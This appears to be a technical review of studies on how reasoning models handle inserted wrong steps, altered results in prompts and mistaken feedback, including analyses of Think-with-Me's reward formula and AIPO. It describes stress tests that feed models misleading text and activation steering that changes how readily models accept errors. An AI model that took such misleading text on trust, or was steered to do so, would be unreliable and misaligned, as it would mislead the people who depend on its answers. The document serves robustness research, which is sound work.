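The questions covered mathematics, science and logic, and every model had solved all of them before the edits. After each edit, the researchers sampled eight continuations and counted the model as robust if at least five reached the right answer. Most models came close to a perfect score. The smallest, R1-Qwen-1.5B, did worst. Early edits did more harm than late ones. EXAONE-Deep-32B and QwQ-32B stayed above 99% even when the researchers inserted five wrong steps and let the models reason between them.

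Recovery often began with an expression of doubt such as "wait". These sentences made up about 15% of ordinary traces, but their share rose sharply after an edit and returned to normal within about five sentences. The paraphrases instead removed most of the hedging, and the models continued in the same confident tone. Accuracy fell more consistently than after any other edit. Von Recum and colleagues infer that doubt helps models recover.

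Recovery also takes time. Not counting the inserted text, QwQ-32B's traces became 16% longer after a wrong step and 167% longer after a Wikipedia paragraph.

The wrong steps may have been less damaging than intended, because at least one of them was correct. In that example, the problem says that putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a result 12 less than nine times the number. The inserted "wrong" step states that 500 plus the original number is 12 less than nine times that number, which is right. A language model wrote these steps, and if many of them were correct, the scores would overstate how well models recover from real errors.

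Sohee Yang and colleagues (2025) were more pessimistic in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* They inserted four kinds of text: uninformative rambling, irrelevant reasoning, reasoning about a slightly different question, and reasoning that leads to a wrong answer. Models were better at identifying such passages when asked to judge them than at recovering from them in their own traces, and larger models weren't reliably better. Von Recum and colleagues point out that the text was inserted before the model had written anything of its own.

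### A wrong result in the prompt

Misleading reasoning can also enter a trace through the prompt. In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) took a correct trace by DeepSeek-R1 and changed one or more digits in its results, but left the steps alone. They then gave a model the question again and presented the altered trace as the model's own "previous thought". The model had already shown it could solve the problem, and it could reason again from scratch.

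The model often copied the false result into its new reasoning. In one multiplication, DeepSeek-R1 worked through the partial products correctly until it had to add 38,697,082 to 159,973,350,017,180. The sum is 159,973,388,714,262, but the model wrote 159,973,389,714,262, which was the altered number from the prompt.

Cui and colleagues score how many of the altered digits a model adopts, from 0.5 for none to 1 for all. They assign 2 to some cases of severe confusion. On word problems with one changed digit, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao scored 1.00, OpenAI's o1 scored 0.67 and o3-mini scored 0.50. The test used only six word problems, and DeepSeek-R1 apparently stopped without answering three of them. These models also date from early 2025.

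Reasoning times may help explain why some models resisted and others didn't. On the three problems it completed, DeepSeek-R1 first took 74 to 150 seconds, but only 14 to 18 seconds when shown the altered trace. o3-mini took longer with the altered trace than without it. DeepSeek-R1 seems to have accepted the number after a light check, while o3-mini seems to have taken the time needed to find the discrepancy. Models were also more likely to reject a result with more altered digits.

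### Why the studies disagree

Differences between models explain little of the disagreement. Von Recum and colleagues measured robustness of 99.3% for QwQ-32B and 94.0% for R1-Llama-8B at the 30% point. Li and Goyal found that the same two models recovered in 79.5% and 81.5% of cases at the 20% point.

Part of the gap comes from differences in scoring. A model that answers every question correctly in 75% of single attempts would get at least five of eight attempts right on 89% of the questions. Li and Goyal counted single attempts, so their scores would be lower even if the models behaved identically.

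The type of error probably matters more. Li and Goyal inserted a long stretch of coherent reasoning about another problem, whereas most of the edits by von Recum and colleagues changed a single step. The connecting phrase may also have contributed. Li and Goyal put "Wait. Let me think" before the distraction, which makes the switch look like a deliberate correction. When von Recum and colleagues added "Wait" after their edits on the logic questions, robustness to unrelated reasoning rose by 20.5 points at the 10% position, but robustness to a wrong step rose by less than one point. The same word may help or hurt depending on whether it leads the model to doubt the inserted text or its own work.

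The altered results are also harder to resist because a model has to redo a long calculation to find one wrong digit in a 15-digit product, whereas it can easily spot an unrelated paragraph. And the false number comes at the end of an apparently complete solution, so little prompts the model to continue.

Position helps to explain the conflicting findings about model size. Among the R1-Qwen models in Li and Goyal's study, the versions with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters recovered in 44.0%, 48.5% and 21.0% of cases when the distraction came at the start. At the 60% position, the figures were 67.0%, 82.5% and 90.5%, so the largest model went from worst to best. This would explain why large models do poorly when the text comes first and well when it comes later in the trace. In the Qwen3 family, however, the smallest model did best at both positions, so position isn't the whole explanation.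 No study has varied the model, error type and position together while keeping the scoring the same.

### Correct answers after faulty reasoning

A model's reasoning trace can stay wrong to the end and still lead to a correct answer. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write the beginning of a solution, stopping just after a simple arithmetic error. They placed this text at the start of a model's trace and let the model continue. They tested Qwen3-4B and three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 (R1-8B, R1-14B and R1-32B) on GSM8K and on MATH500, a harder set of mathematics problems.

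On GSM8K, the R1 models corrected the error within the trace in fewer than 6% of runs. In another 55–77%, the trace reached the wrong conclusion but the final answer was right. In one problem, a woman uses three eggs for breakfast and four for baking. R1-32B accepted that 3 + 4 = 6 and ended its reasoning at $20, then recalculated with 7 and gave the correct answer, $18. Qwen3-4B corrected the error within the trace more often, in 42.7% of its runs on GSM8K and 81.9% on MATH500.

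The models rarely recovered from their own errors. When no error was inserted, R1-8B gave a right answer after a wrong trace in 1.9% of its runs on GSM8K, and the share was below 1% in every other case. Phan and colleagues call these recovery rates, but they are shares of all runs, most of which contained no error to recover from. R1-8B's trace was wrong in 17.5% of its runs, so it recovered from about 11% of its faulty traces. For R1-14B, the rate was about 7%, far below the 77% for runs with an inserted error.

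Models also make their own errors mostly on problems that are hard for them, whereas the inserted errors are placed in problems they can usually solve. A model that would never write 3 + 4 = 6 by itself can correct that inserted error by redoing the sum. If it has misunderstood the problem, redoing the work will probably lead to the same wrong answer.

Phan and colleagues believe that the models detect the inserted error internally and correct it without writing that they did. To check that the models weren't ignoring the trace and solving the problem from scratch, the researchers hid the question. The R1 models still recovered in 41–67% of GSM8K runs, so they must have used the trace. This doesn't show that they detected an error, because the trace contained the numbers 3 and 4, and a model that writes out the solution again may simply add them correctly.

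### The critique direction

The researchers then looked for signs of this ability in the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes as it processes a token. They took 1,000 questions that a model answered correctly both with an inserted error and without one. For each layer, they averaged the activations over the words of the final answer, then subtracted the average without the error from the average with the error. They call the resulting list of numbers, *v*, the critique vector. It specifies a direction in the space of possible activations.

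To steer a model, they add a multiple of this vector at one layer while the model writes:

steered activation = original activation + *αv*

A positive *α* should make the model more critical and a negative one less so. Among the words the vector makes more likely, "Wait", "but" and "however" ranked near the top for R1-32B, and "wrongly" and "Nope" did for Qwen3-4B.

Steering had its clearest effect on problems with inserted errors. With *α* = 1, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on these GSM8K problems rose from 77% to nearly 90%, and with *α* = −1 it fell to just above 50%. On ProcessBench, in which models look for the first error in a written solution, positive steering raised the detection of faulty solutions by about 5% and overall accuracy by 1.8 to 2.5 points. It also lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy on solutions without errors, so part of the effect was that the model became more likely to report an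 error whether or not there was one. The researchers also tried steering with the input representation of the word "wrong" as a simple alternative, but this had no consistent effect.

Steering mostly produced small gains on ordinary problems. The largest was on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, where Qwen3-4B improved from 46.7% to 53.3%, or about two problems. Steering in the opposite direction also raised the score, to 50.0%. The same model's improvement on GSM8K, from 57.7% to 62.9%, is hard to interpret because elsewhere in the paper it answers 96% of the questions correctly without steering.

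It is also uncertain what the vector represents. The runs used to build it differ both in whether the trace contained an error and in whether the model corrected one. To address this, Phan and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of run apart, then applied it to runs in which the model failed to recover. It labelled 64–68% of them as recoveries, compared with about 99% of real recoveries. They treat the lower figure as close to chance. But a classifier that responded only to successful correction should have labelled very few failures as recoveries, so this one was probably also responding to the presence of an error in the trace. The steering results show that the vector influences how readily models find and repair errors, but not that models use it to judge whether a criticism is right.

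### From inserted text to labelled feedback

None of these experiments labels the inserted text as someone else's comment. The test by Cui and colleagues comes closest, but its prompt attributes the text to the model itself. A label could make a model either more or less likely to follow a wrong step. Tags around outside comments, which some feedback systems use, would let a model treat a claim as something to check before building on it. But a label can also make a claim seem more authoritative, and the models in the previous section abandoned many correct answers after a message that was plainly external. It hardly matters which model wrote a distraction, but the models weren't told who had written it, so that finding doesn't show how a label would affect them.

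Cui and colleagues warned models either that the earlier reasoning might be wrong, or that it was wrong and they should ignore it. On the word problems, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao still adopted every altered digit. DeepSeek-R1's adoption rate fell from 1.00 to 0.83 with either warning, which may reflect a single problem. Its rate fell to zero only when the researchers began its reply with a statement that its previous thinking was incorrect, and this method worsened its results on multiplication problems.

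How far these results apply to ordinary feedback probably depends on what the inserted text says. A reviewer is unlikely to interrupt with the solution to an unrelated problem, so Li and Goyal's scores may be weak evidence of how models handle ordinary feedback. Wrong calculations and invented facts are closer to what a mistaken reviewer might write, and so are the deliberately flawed traces that some developers now use in training. But the tested models would seldom make GPT-5's arithmetic slips themselves. The low recovery from self-made errors suggests that feedback matching a model's own misunderstanding may be much harder to reject.

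## Think-with-Me: feedback during reasoning and a reward with an accuracy term

Think-with-Me, a system that Wang and colleagues described in January 2026, interrupts a model while it reasons and inserts outside comments between tags. In their list of limitations, they say that the accuracy term in their training reward helps the model give less weight to harmful feedback, but they never test this directly. Their reward formula does show when ignoring a wrong comment would increase the reward, and their ablations (experiments that remove or change one part of a system at a time) provide some indirect evidence.

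### How the system works

Wang and colleagues wanted to prevent overthinking, where a model keeps checking an answer it has already settled, and overshoot, where it reasons past a correct answer and replaces it with a wrong one. To find good moments to intervene, they studied R1-Qwen-32B's reasoning traces on 200 MATH500 questions. Words such as "wait" and "but" usually started new checking or exploration. More reasoning after such a word tended to help if the trace didn't yet contain the right answer, and to hurt if it did.

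The finished system uses a smaller model, R1-Qwen-7B, and works as follows:

1. The model reasons until it writes one of these words, and the software pauses it.
2. An evaluator reads the question and the reasoning so far, without seeing the correct answer. The evaluator is either a person or a proxy, usually Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct.
3. The evaluator judges the reasoning's rationality (whether the steps are valid and the facts sound) and its completeness (whether it has reached a final answer).
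4. The software inserts the feedback between tags, and the model continues from there.
5. The cycle repeats until the model ends its reasoning. After ten rounds, the software ends it and the model has to answer.

The two judgements combine into four verdicts. When the reasoning is rational, the feedback is to stop and answer if the reasoning is complete, and to continue if it is not. The two verdicts for irrational reasoning come with a suggestion for improving it.

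In *Deep Interaction*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have a person edit the reasoning after the model has answered, rather than during reasoning, and the model then tries again. They note that current models don't natively support pausing for confirmation, which is why Think-with-Me needs outside software to interrupt the model. Their method puts the person's edits in bold so that the model pays more attention to them, which is sensible if the edits are right but is the opposite of discounting them.

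With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, Think-with-Me scored 73.85% on AIME24, the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. R1-Qwen-7B alone scored 40.00% and the larger QwQ-32B scored 66.66% under the same limit, which hurts models that write long traces. With a limit of about 32,000 tokens, Think-with-Me scored 75.94% and R1-Qwen-7B alone scored 50.00%.

The reduction in length is less certain. Wang and colleagues say that Think-with-Me's reasoning on AIME24 was 81% shorter than QwQ-32B's under the 8,000-token limit. But their results list 4,053 tokens for QwQ-32B and either 1,183 or 1,998 for Think-with-Me, depending on the table, which would make it 71% or 51% shorter.

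The proxy, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, is worse at hard problems than R1-Qwen-7B, the model it judges. On its own, the proxy solved 16.67% of AIME24 and 10.29% of the programming problems in LiveCodeBench, while R1-Qwen-7B solved 40.00% and 22.29%. A proxy that solves so few of these problems presumably misjudges many attempts at them, even though checking a solution can be easier than finding one. Wang and colleagues didn't count the misjudgments.

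### The reward and the claim about harmful feedback

Wang and colleagues trained the model with GRPO on mathematics problems. It made eight attempts at each question, and every attempt went through the full cycle of pauses and feedback, so the model met whatever mistakes the proxy made along the way. The reward for an attempt is the sum of three terms:

- *Correctness*: 1 if the final answer is right, otherwise 0.
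- *Format*: 1 if the output has the required layout, with tagged feedback inside the reasoning, otherwise 0.
- *Length*: 0.5 − (length − shortest)/(longest − shortest), where "shortest" and "longest" are the lengths of the shortest and longest attempts in the group.

A correct answer therefore scores from 0.5 for the shortest attempt to −0.5 for the longest. A wrong answer gets the same length penalty but no bonus, because the formula replaces any positive value with 0.

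None of the reward terms measures how the model responded to feedback. The format term requires feedback to be present in the trace, but its value is the same whether or not the model followed it.

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues warn that a biased proxy or a very subjective person may give misleading feedback that distorts the reasoning after it. They say the reward includes an accuracy term to help the model "implicitly downweight harmful feedback", but they offer this as a reason for the design and cite no result to support it. They also admit that the system has no explicit mechanism for correcting wrong feedback and remains vulnerable to it. To address this, they suggest letting several proxies vote, checking facts against retrieved documents, adding a reward term for feedback quality, and training the model specifically to withstand poor feedback.

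### When ignoring a false "stop" pays

Suppose the model has reached a wrong answer, and the proxy mistakenly calls the reasoning complete and tells it to stop. If the model stops and its attempt is the shortest in the group, it gets 0 for correctness, 1 for format and 0 for length, a total of 1. If it continues until its attempt is the longest in the group, it gets 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5 if it finds the right answer, and 0 + 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 if it doesn't.

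| Answer so far | Stops at once | Continues to the longest length, ends right | Continues to the longest length, ends wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Right | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Let *q* be the chance that continuing leads from the wrong answer to the right one. The expected reward for continuing is 0.5 + *q*, which exceeds the 1.0 for stopping only if *q* is above 50%. If the reward measured only accuracy, stopping would earn 0 and continuing would earn *q* on average, so any chance of success would justify ignoring the proxy. GRPO rescales the rewards within each group but keeps their order.

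The 50% threshold applies only to the longest attempt. An attempt that ends three-quarters of the way from the shortest length to the longest needs a 25% chance of success, and one that ends at or before the halfway point needs only a chance above zero. The length term therefore mainly discourages the model from ignoring a false "stop" on problems that need a lot of extra work. The proxy is probably also most likely to be wrong on these problems.

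The table omits the proxy's message because the reward depends only on what the model does. If the answer is wrong and the proxy correctly tells the model to continue, the rewards are the same as for the false "stop". The length term therefore discourages the model from following good advice to continue, as well as from ignoring bad advice to stop. A false alarm is the easiest mistake to resist under this reward. When the answer is already right, stopping earns 2.5, while continuing to the longest length earns at most 1.5, even if the model keeps its answer.

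In practice, the model isn't told which row of the table applies. Suppose it can't distinguish a correct "stop" from a false one, and that a share *s* of all "stop" messages arrive when the answer is right. Obeying them all earns 2.5*s* + 1.0(1 − *s*) = 1 + 1.5*s* on average. Continuing to the longest length never earns more than 1.5. So if more than a third of the messages are correct, obeying them all earns more, even if continuing would repair every wrong answer. To learn to reject only the false ones, the model needs its own evidence that the answer is wrong.

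False approvals may be common. In *ReFlect* (2026), nine ways of checking the work of models with about 70 billion parameters all had false-approval rates between 76% and 98%. One of the nine used the known solution and should have caught every error, so poor judgement by the checkers probably doesn't fully explain these rates.

How much a false approval lowers accuracy depends on how many errors the model would otherwise have corrected. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* also reports a test in which a chemistry model was told that its answer was correct, whether or not it was. Most of its answers were wrong, yet its accuracy after this feedback was higher than after a neutral review, by less than a point. The model seldom repaired wrong answers even after a neutral review, so false praise could prevent few corrections. A false "stop" in the middle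 of a difficult problem could do more harm, because the model may not have finished its work.

### Changing the weights of the reward

Wang and colleagues trained further versions of the model with different weights on the reward's three terms, written in the order correctness, format, length. A reward of (1,0,0) counts only correctness, and (1,1,1) is the full reward. For (0,0,0), they used the untrained model in the feedback system. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

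| Version | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME24 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, no feedback | 87.65% | 84.05% | 40.00% | 22.25% | 22.29% |
| Feedback, untrained (0,0,0) | 88.09% | 75.23% | 36.67% | 37.24% | 28.00% |
| Feedback, accuracy only (1,0,0) | 88.56% | 85.00% | 40.00% | 40.31% | 22.77% |
| Feedback, full reward (1,1,1) | 95.80% | 90.60% | 73.85% | 65.22% | 34.57% |

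The results on MATH500 are the most favourable to the claim. Adding the feedback system to the untrained model lowered its accuracy from 84.05% to 75.23% and shortened its traces from 1,864 to 1,068 tokens on average. False instructions to stop would produce this pattern. Training for accuracy alone then raised the score to 85.00%, as one would expect if the model had learned to discount those instructions. But it may instead have learned to work with interruptions and tags it had never seen, or improved at mathematics problems like those in its training.

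On LiveCodeBench, the accuracy reward had the opposite effect. The untrained model had gained from the feedback, but training for accuracy alone lowered its score from 28.00% to 22.77%, a loss of about nine of the 175 problems. The training data contained only mathematics, and a drop this size could be due to chance.

With the accuracy reward alone, the model scored within one point of its score without feedback on four of the five sets. A model that ignored all feedback would get similar scores. However, its traces on all four sets were less than two-thirds as long as those of the model alone, so either the feedback or the ten-round limit was still cutting its reasoning short. The similar scores may be a coincidence, but they are consistent with the concern that an accuracy reward could teach a model to discount good and bad comments alike.

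The GPQA results don't help settle this because the paper reports two incompatible sets. The full system scored 65.22% in most tables but 29.90% in a comparison of different times for giving feedback, with the same average length in both. The model alone scored 22.25% in the first set and 15.23% in the second, so the full system's improvement is either about 43 points or about 15.

The large gains on AIME24 came only with the full reward. The next table gives the AIME24 results and the hurdle calculated above for every set of weights. Ignoring a false "stop" and continuing to the longest length raises the expected reward only if the chance of success exceeds this hurdle, which equals the length weight divided by twice the correctness weight.

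| Weights (correctness, format, length) | Hurdle | Accuracy | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | Any chance | 40.00% | 2,167 |
| (1, 1, 0) | Any chance | 45.56% | 2,073 |
| (1, 1, 0.5) | 25% | 45.56% | 2,370 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 50% | 73.85% | 1,998 |
| (1, 0.5, 1) | 50% | 42.22% | 2,156 |
| (0.5, 1, 1) | 100% | 44.44% | 2,386 |

Both rewards that leave out length did far worse than the full one. They have the lowest hurdles, so they should have done best if resistance to false "stop" messages explained the scores. The model's traces also became longer when the correctness weight was halved, even though this raises the hurdle to 100% and should make the model stop earlier.

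Wang and colleagues conclude from these results that all three terms are necessary. Halving the weight of correctness cut the score from 73.85% to 44.44%, but halving the weight of format, which has nothing to do with whether an answer or a comment is right, cut it to 42.22%. The drop from halving correctness therefore may not show that the accuracy term itself is important.

The drop after halving the format weight is surprising for another reason. Once all eight attempts at a question have the required format, the format term adds the same amount to each reward, and GRPO removes it by subtracting the group's average. Its weight can therefore matter only while some attempts still get the format wrong. That could affect early training, but a loss of more than 30 points seems large for such an effect. Ordinary variation between training runs may partly explain the drop. Wang and colleagues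 list a single random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in a run), which suggests they trained each version once.

They also seem to have measured the full system differently from the others. Scores of 42.22%, 44.44% and 45.56% fit whole numbers of correct answers out of 90, or three attempts at each of the 30 problems. The full system's 73.85% can't be a score out of 90, but it fits 709 out of 960, or 32 attempts at each problem. The full system scored 65.56% in a separate comparison with three attempts per problem. Halving the correctness weight lowers the score by 21 points from that figure, instead of 29. The difference is still large, though less reliable.

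When Wang and colleagues replaced GRPO with supervised fine-tuning, the model scored 63.33% on AIME24. That is far better than with any of the partial rewards, and only about two points below the full system's score out of 90. Most of the improvement on AIME24 evidently doesn't require reinforcement learning with an accuracy term.

The full reward may have helped by teaching the model to stop at better moments, which can raise accuracy a lot on its own. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) estimates that a version of Qwen3 would improve from 58.3% to 91.7% on the 2025 AIME problems if it always stopped at the best point in its reasoning. No real system can identify that point every time, but a proxy that often detects a finished solution could achieve part of this gain. The model would then improve by following correct feedback, even if it hadn't learned to reject wrong feedback.

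All these scores are final accuracies after whatever feedback the proxy gave. Unlike Xu and colleagues in ReCrit, Wang and colleagues didn't record answers before and after each comment, so the rates of harmful flips and useful corrections are unknown.

The ablations of the feedback itself have the same limitation. Inserting the comments without tags lowered AIME24 accuracy from 73.85% to 57.91%. This is Wang and colleagues' closest test of whether labels matter. It suggests that labels help a model use comments, but it doesn't show whether they help the model reject wrong ones. Reducing the four verdicts to "complete" and "incomplete" lowered accuracy to 44.06%, so the model apparently benefited from the extra detail.

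### Better proxies and human evaluators

Wang and colleagues also ran the system with three different proxies. To measure the quality of each one, they had the proxy and a person judge the same pauses on 90 MATH500 problems, then calculated Fleiss' kappa. Kappa is 0 when two judges agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree.

| Proxy | Agreement with people | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME24 | LiveCodeBench |
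|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.45 | 93.33% | 87.20% | 63.33% | 29.14% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 0.51 | 95.80% | 90.60% | 73.85% | 34.86% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.68 | 96.67% | 92.67% | 76.56% | 40.57% |

Accuracy rose with agreement on all four sets, and on AIME24 it was 13 points higher with the strongest proxy than with the weakest. The model evidently depended on the quality of its feedback, so it hadn't learned to ignore feedback entirely. But the comparison can't show how the model responded to wrong comments, because a better proxy presumably makes fewer of them and also gives better suggestions. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of quality, since the person and the proxy can make the same mistake.

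In the human trial, five graduate students in computer science took the proxy's place. They chose one of the four verdicts by pressing a button and could add a suggestion. Their comments averaged 19 tokens on GSM8K, against the proxy's 72, and 47 on AIME24, against 389. Over 90 attempts on each set, accuracy was similar with either kind of feedback. It was higher with the students' feedback on the 2025 AIME problems (61.11% against 55.56%) and slightly lower on GPQA (64.44% against 66.67%), but with samples of this size, such differences can't be distinguished from chance. The students must sometimes have been wrong, particularly about graduate-level science outside their field. Wang and colleagues could have identified those cases and used them as a natural sample of mistaken human feedback, but they report only overall results.

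None of the Think-with-Me experiments deliberately gives the model wrong feedback, but one example includes feedback that is partly wrong. The problem is to compute 1 raised to an enormous power, and the model had correctly noted that the base is 1 and the exponent is huge. The evaluator called this reasoning incorrect, but also suggested using the fact that 1 raised to any power is 1. The model took the suggestion and gave the right answer. Following the feedback was the best choice because the suggestion was good, so an accuracy reward would have encouraged the model to trust such comments more, even though the evaluator had misjudged its reasoning.

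The Think-with-Me paper also reports that its system does well on SEP, a set of tasks in which the prompt contains a second, low-priority instruction that the model should ignore. But the misleading text is in the task itself, and the proxy's feedback is meant to help, so a model could do well on this test by trusting the proxy completely.

An experiment in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) comes closer to what is missing, though it doesn't label the errors as feedback. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to turn solutions into partial ones containing mistakes, then asked several models to continue them. A model trained to verify solutions recovered significantly better than both the original model and one trained only to generate answers. If the generation training rewarded correct answers, as is usual, this suggests that practice in checking improves recovery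 more than rewarding correct answers does.

### Whether feedback can increase uncertainty

Wang and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why feedback should help. Their Proposition 1 says:

*H*(*T* | *C*, *F*) ≤ *H*(*T* | *C*)

Here *T* is the target (the correct answer), *C* is the context so far and *F* is the feedback. *H* is conditional entropy, which measures the uncertainty that remains once the items after the bar are known. It is 0 bits when one answer is certain and 1 bit when two answers are equally likely. The difference between the two sides is the information the feedback adds about the answer, which can't be negative. Wang and colleagues infer that feedback designed to guide the model towards the target will reduce the model's uncertainty, and therefore the need for repeated checking.

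The inequality is a standard result in information theory, but it holds on average over all possible messages, so a single message can still increase uncertainty. The inequality also assumes that the probabilities are correct, including the probability that the feedback is wrong.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and the model's evidence makes A 90% likely to be right. The model's uncertainty is 0.47 bits. A proxy that is right 80% of the time then names one of the answers.

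- If the proxy names A, the probability of A rises to 97% and the uncertainty falls to 0.18 bits.
- If the proxy names B, the probability of A falls to 69% and the uncertainty rises to 0.89 bits.

The proxy names A 74% of the time, so the average uncertainty falls from 0.47 bits before feedback to 0.36 bits after it. The proposition requires this fall in the average, even though the uncertainty nearly doubles when the proxy names B. A model that weighs the feedback correctly still answers A after the proxy names B, and it is right 90% of the time overall.

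Now suppose the model trusts the proxy too much and treats it as 99% reliable. When the proxy names B, the model becomes 92% confident in B and switches. It always ends up with the proxy's answer, so its accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, but it also becomes more certain. Its average uncertainty, measured by its own probabilities, falls to 0.12 bits.

A model like this would probably also stop checking sooner, which is the benefit Wang and colleagues expect from lower uncertainty. Shorter reasoning is therefore not evidence that the feedback was right or that the model weighed it well. Showing that feedback helps requires measuring how it changes the probability of the correct answer.

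*interwhen* (2026), which also gives a model feedback during its reasoning, made this measurement. It replayed saved traces by a Qwen3 reasoning model up to each comment from a verifier, once with the comment and once without. Each time, it made the model begin its final answer immediately and recorded the probability the model gave to the correct option out of four. The comments raised that probability by an average of 32.6 percentage points in maze problems and 7.9 points in map problems. These averages cover every comment, so they could include some that made the correct answer less likely. Applying the same method separately to correct and mistaken comments, before and after training with an accuracy term, would directly test the claim about Think-with-Me.

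## AIPO and the conditions under which an accuracy reward could filter bad advice

*AIPO* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) argues, as Think-with-Me does more briefly, that an accuracy reward should protect a model from bad advice. In AIPO's method, the model asks for advice during training. Neither paper tests the argument, but it is simple enough to put into numbers. Whether it holds depends on how often the advice was wrong in training and on whether the model can check it.

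### Advice on request

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model learns only from attempts that it produces by itself, so a problem it never solves gives it no successful attempt to learn from. AIPO (Active and Interactive Policy Optimization) lets the model consult three collaborators when it gets stuck. Each is a language model with its own instructions:

- *The verify agent* checks a conclusion and returns a verdict. If the verdict is "incorrect", it adds a reason and a suggested correction.
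- *The knowledge agent* answers a question with six short documents.
- *The reasoning agent* solves a sub-problem and returns a brief worked answer.

The model writes its request between tags, the software inserts the reply, and the model continues from there. It can do this up to three times per attempt. Liu and colleagues mostly trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which isn't a reasoning model in the sense used here, but they found similar gains with a small distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. The collaborators were either copies of the model being trained or a much stronger model, Qwen3-30B. After training, the model answers without collaborators.

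Across eight benchmarks, the 7B model averaged 33.3% after ordinary GRPO, 35.4% after AIPO with copies of itself as collaborators, and 37.1% after AIPO with the stronger model.

Many methods that add outside text to an attempt exclude it from the weight update, so the model learns only from its own words. AIPO includes that text, so when an attempt earns an above-average reward, training makes the collaborators' words more likely as well as the model's. When Liu and colleagues excluded the outside text from the update, the average score fell to about 32.8%, slightly below ordinary GRPO, even though the model could still consult its collaborators during training. The gain therefore seems to come from learning to write what the collaborators write. The model may also have learned something from practice in using advice, but tests without collaborators wouldn't show it.

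### The argument, and what the experiments leave out

Liu and colleagues accept that a collaborator can invent facts and that one error can spread through the rest of an attempt. They argue that the reward limits the damage because it depends on whether the final answer is correct. Attempts tend to fail when they follow bad advice and succeed when they use good advice, so training should gradually favour the model's better uses of advice. They also cite earlier work in which models trained with verifiable rewards learned to filter noisy information. They don't claim that AIPO can withstand a deliberately misleading collaborator, and they say they haven't studied that case.

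Liu and colleagues don't corrupt the advice or vary how often it is wrong in any of their experiments. They do instruct the knowledge agent to make one of its six documents unhelpful, meaning slightly off-topic or mildly misleading but not outright false. The agent also sees the known answer to the training question, so its other five documents are probably more reliable than ordinary feedback. Liu and colleagues say the unhelpful document trains the model to be robust, but they never test this against training with six useful documents.

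The runs with weak collaborators give some indirect evidence. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved only 9.8% of the AIME24 problems, so its copies must have given much bad advice on hard questions. Training with that advice still beat ordinary GRPO by about two points. Imperfect advice evidently doesn't have to ruin training, but the result doesn't show that the model learned to recognise bad advice.

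Two parts of AIPO's design may work against discounting bad advice. The training prompt tells the model not to "ignore or contradict" a reply without justification, and the weight update treats all text in a successful attempt alike. Suppose the verify agent wrongly rejects a correct step, but the model overrules it and reaches the right answer. The attempt gets a positive advantage, so training makes both the mistaken objection and the model's rebuttal more likely. AIPO also sets a minimum strength for updates on outside text, so that words the model would hardly ever have written still have an effect. Reinforcing the objection could be harmless, or even useful, if the model learns to raise an objection and then answer it, but it could also teach the model to make the verify agent's mistake.

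The verify agent's instructions include an example in which the verdict can mislead but the explanation helps. The agent has to check the argument that dolphins are mammals because dolphins and mammals are both warm-blooded. The sample reply is "incorrect", because birds are warm-blooded too. The argument does fail, but its conclusion is true. A model that reads only the verdict might abandon that conclusion, but with the explanation it can keep the conclusion and look for a better argument.

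### When keeping a flagged answer pays

An invented case shows when an accuracy reward would favour resisting criticism. A model answers a question, a critic flags some answers as wrong, and the model either keeps or revises each flagged answer. As before, *p* is the share of first answers that are correct. Three more quantities describe the critic and the revision:

- *a* is the false-alarm rate, the share of correct answers that the critic flags.
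- *b* is the share of wrong answers that it flags.
- *r* is the chance that revising a wrong answer fixes it.

Assume that revising a correct answer always breaks it, and that the model can't tell a false alarm from a true one. A model that revises every flagged answer then has a harmful-flip rate *h* of *a* and a correction rate *c* of *br*. Putting these rates into the earlier break-even condition shows that accuracy favours keeping flagged answers only when

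*pa* > (1 − *p*)*br*

Let *p* = 0.6, *b* = 0.9, *r* = 0.5 and *a* = 0.1. A model that revises every flagged answer keeps its correct answers on 54% of all questions and fixes wrong ones on another 18%, for an accuracy of 72%. A model that ignores the critic stays at 60%. Training for accuracy should therefore teach the model to revise flagged answers.

Suppose the trained model is then paired with a worse critic, which flags half of all correct answers. If the model responds the same way as before, its accuracy is 30% + 18% = 48%, 12 points lower than if it ignored the critic.

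| What the model does | *a* = 0 | *a* = 0.1 | *a* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps every answer | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Revises every flagged answer | 78% | 72% | 48% |
| Revises only when the flag is right | 78% | 78% | 78% |

The break-even false-alarm rate is 30%. With *a* = 0.5, keeping the flagged answers is better than revising them, even though more than half are wrong, because revision corrects only half of the wrong answers and makes all the right ones wrong.

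The last row shows what the model could gain by judging each message. Its advantage over the row above is *pa*, the share of all questions on which the critic raises a false alarm, which is 6 points when *a* = 0.1 and 30 points when *a* = 0.5. When the critic is reliable, the model therefore has little to gain from learning to check the critic's comments. That is one reason to deliberately include wrong input in training, as some developers do.

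With *a* = 0.1 and the other values unchanged, revising increases the expected reward only while *p* is below about 82%, so ignoring the critic could become the better-rewarded choice as the model improves during training. Similarly, training on easy questions could teach a model to dismiss a critic it would learn to trust if trained on hard ones.

A critic's reliability can change during training too. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes a verifier that judged answers without seeing the correct one. It rejected 68% of wrong answers from weaker models but 17% from stronger ones. If *p* stayed at 0.6 and *r* at 0.5, that drop in *b* would lower the break-even false-alarm rate from 23% to 6%.

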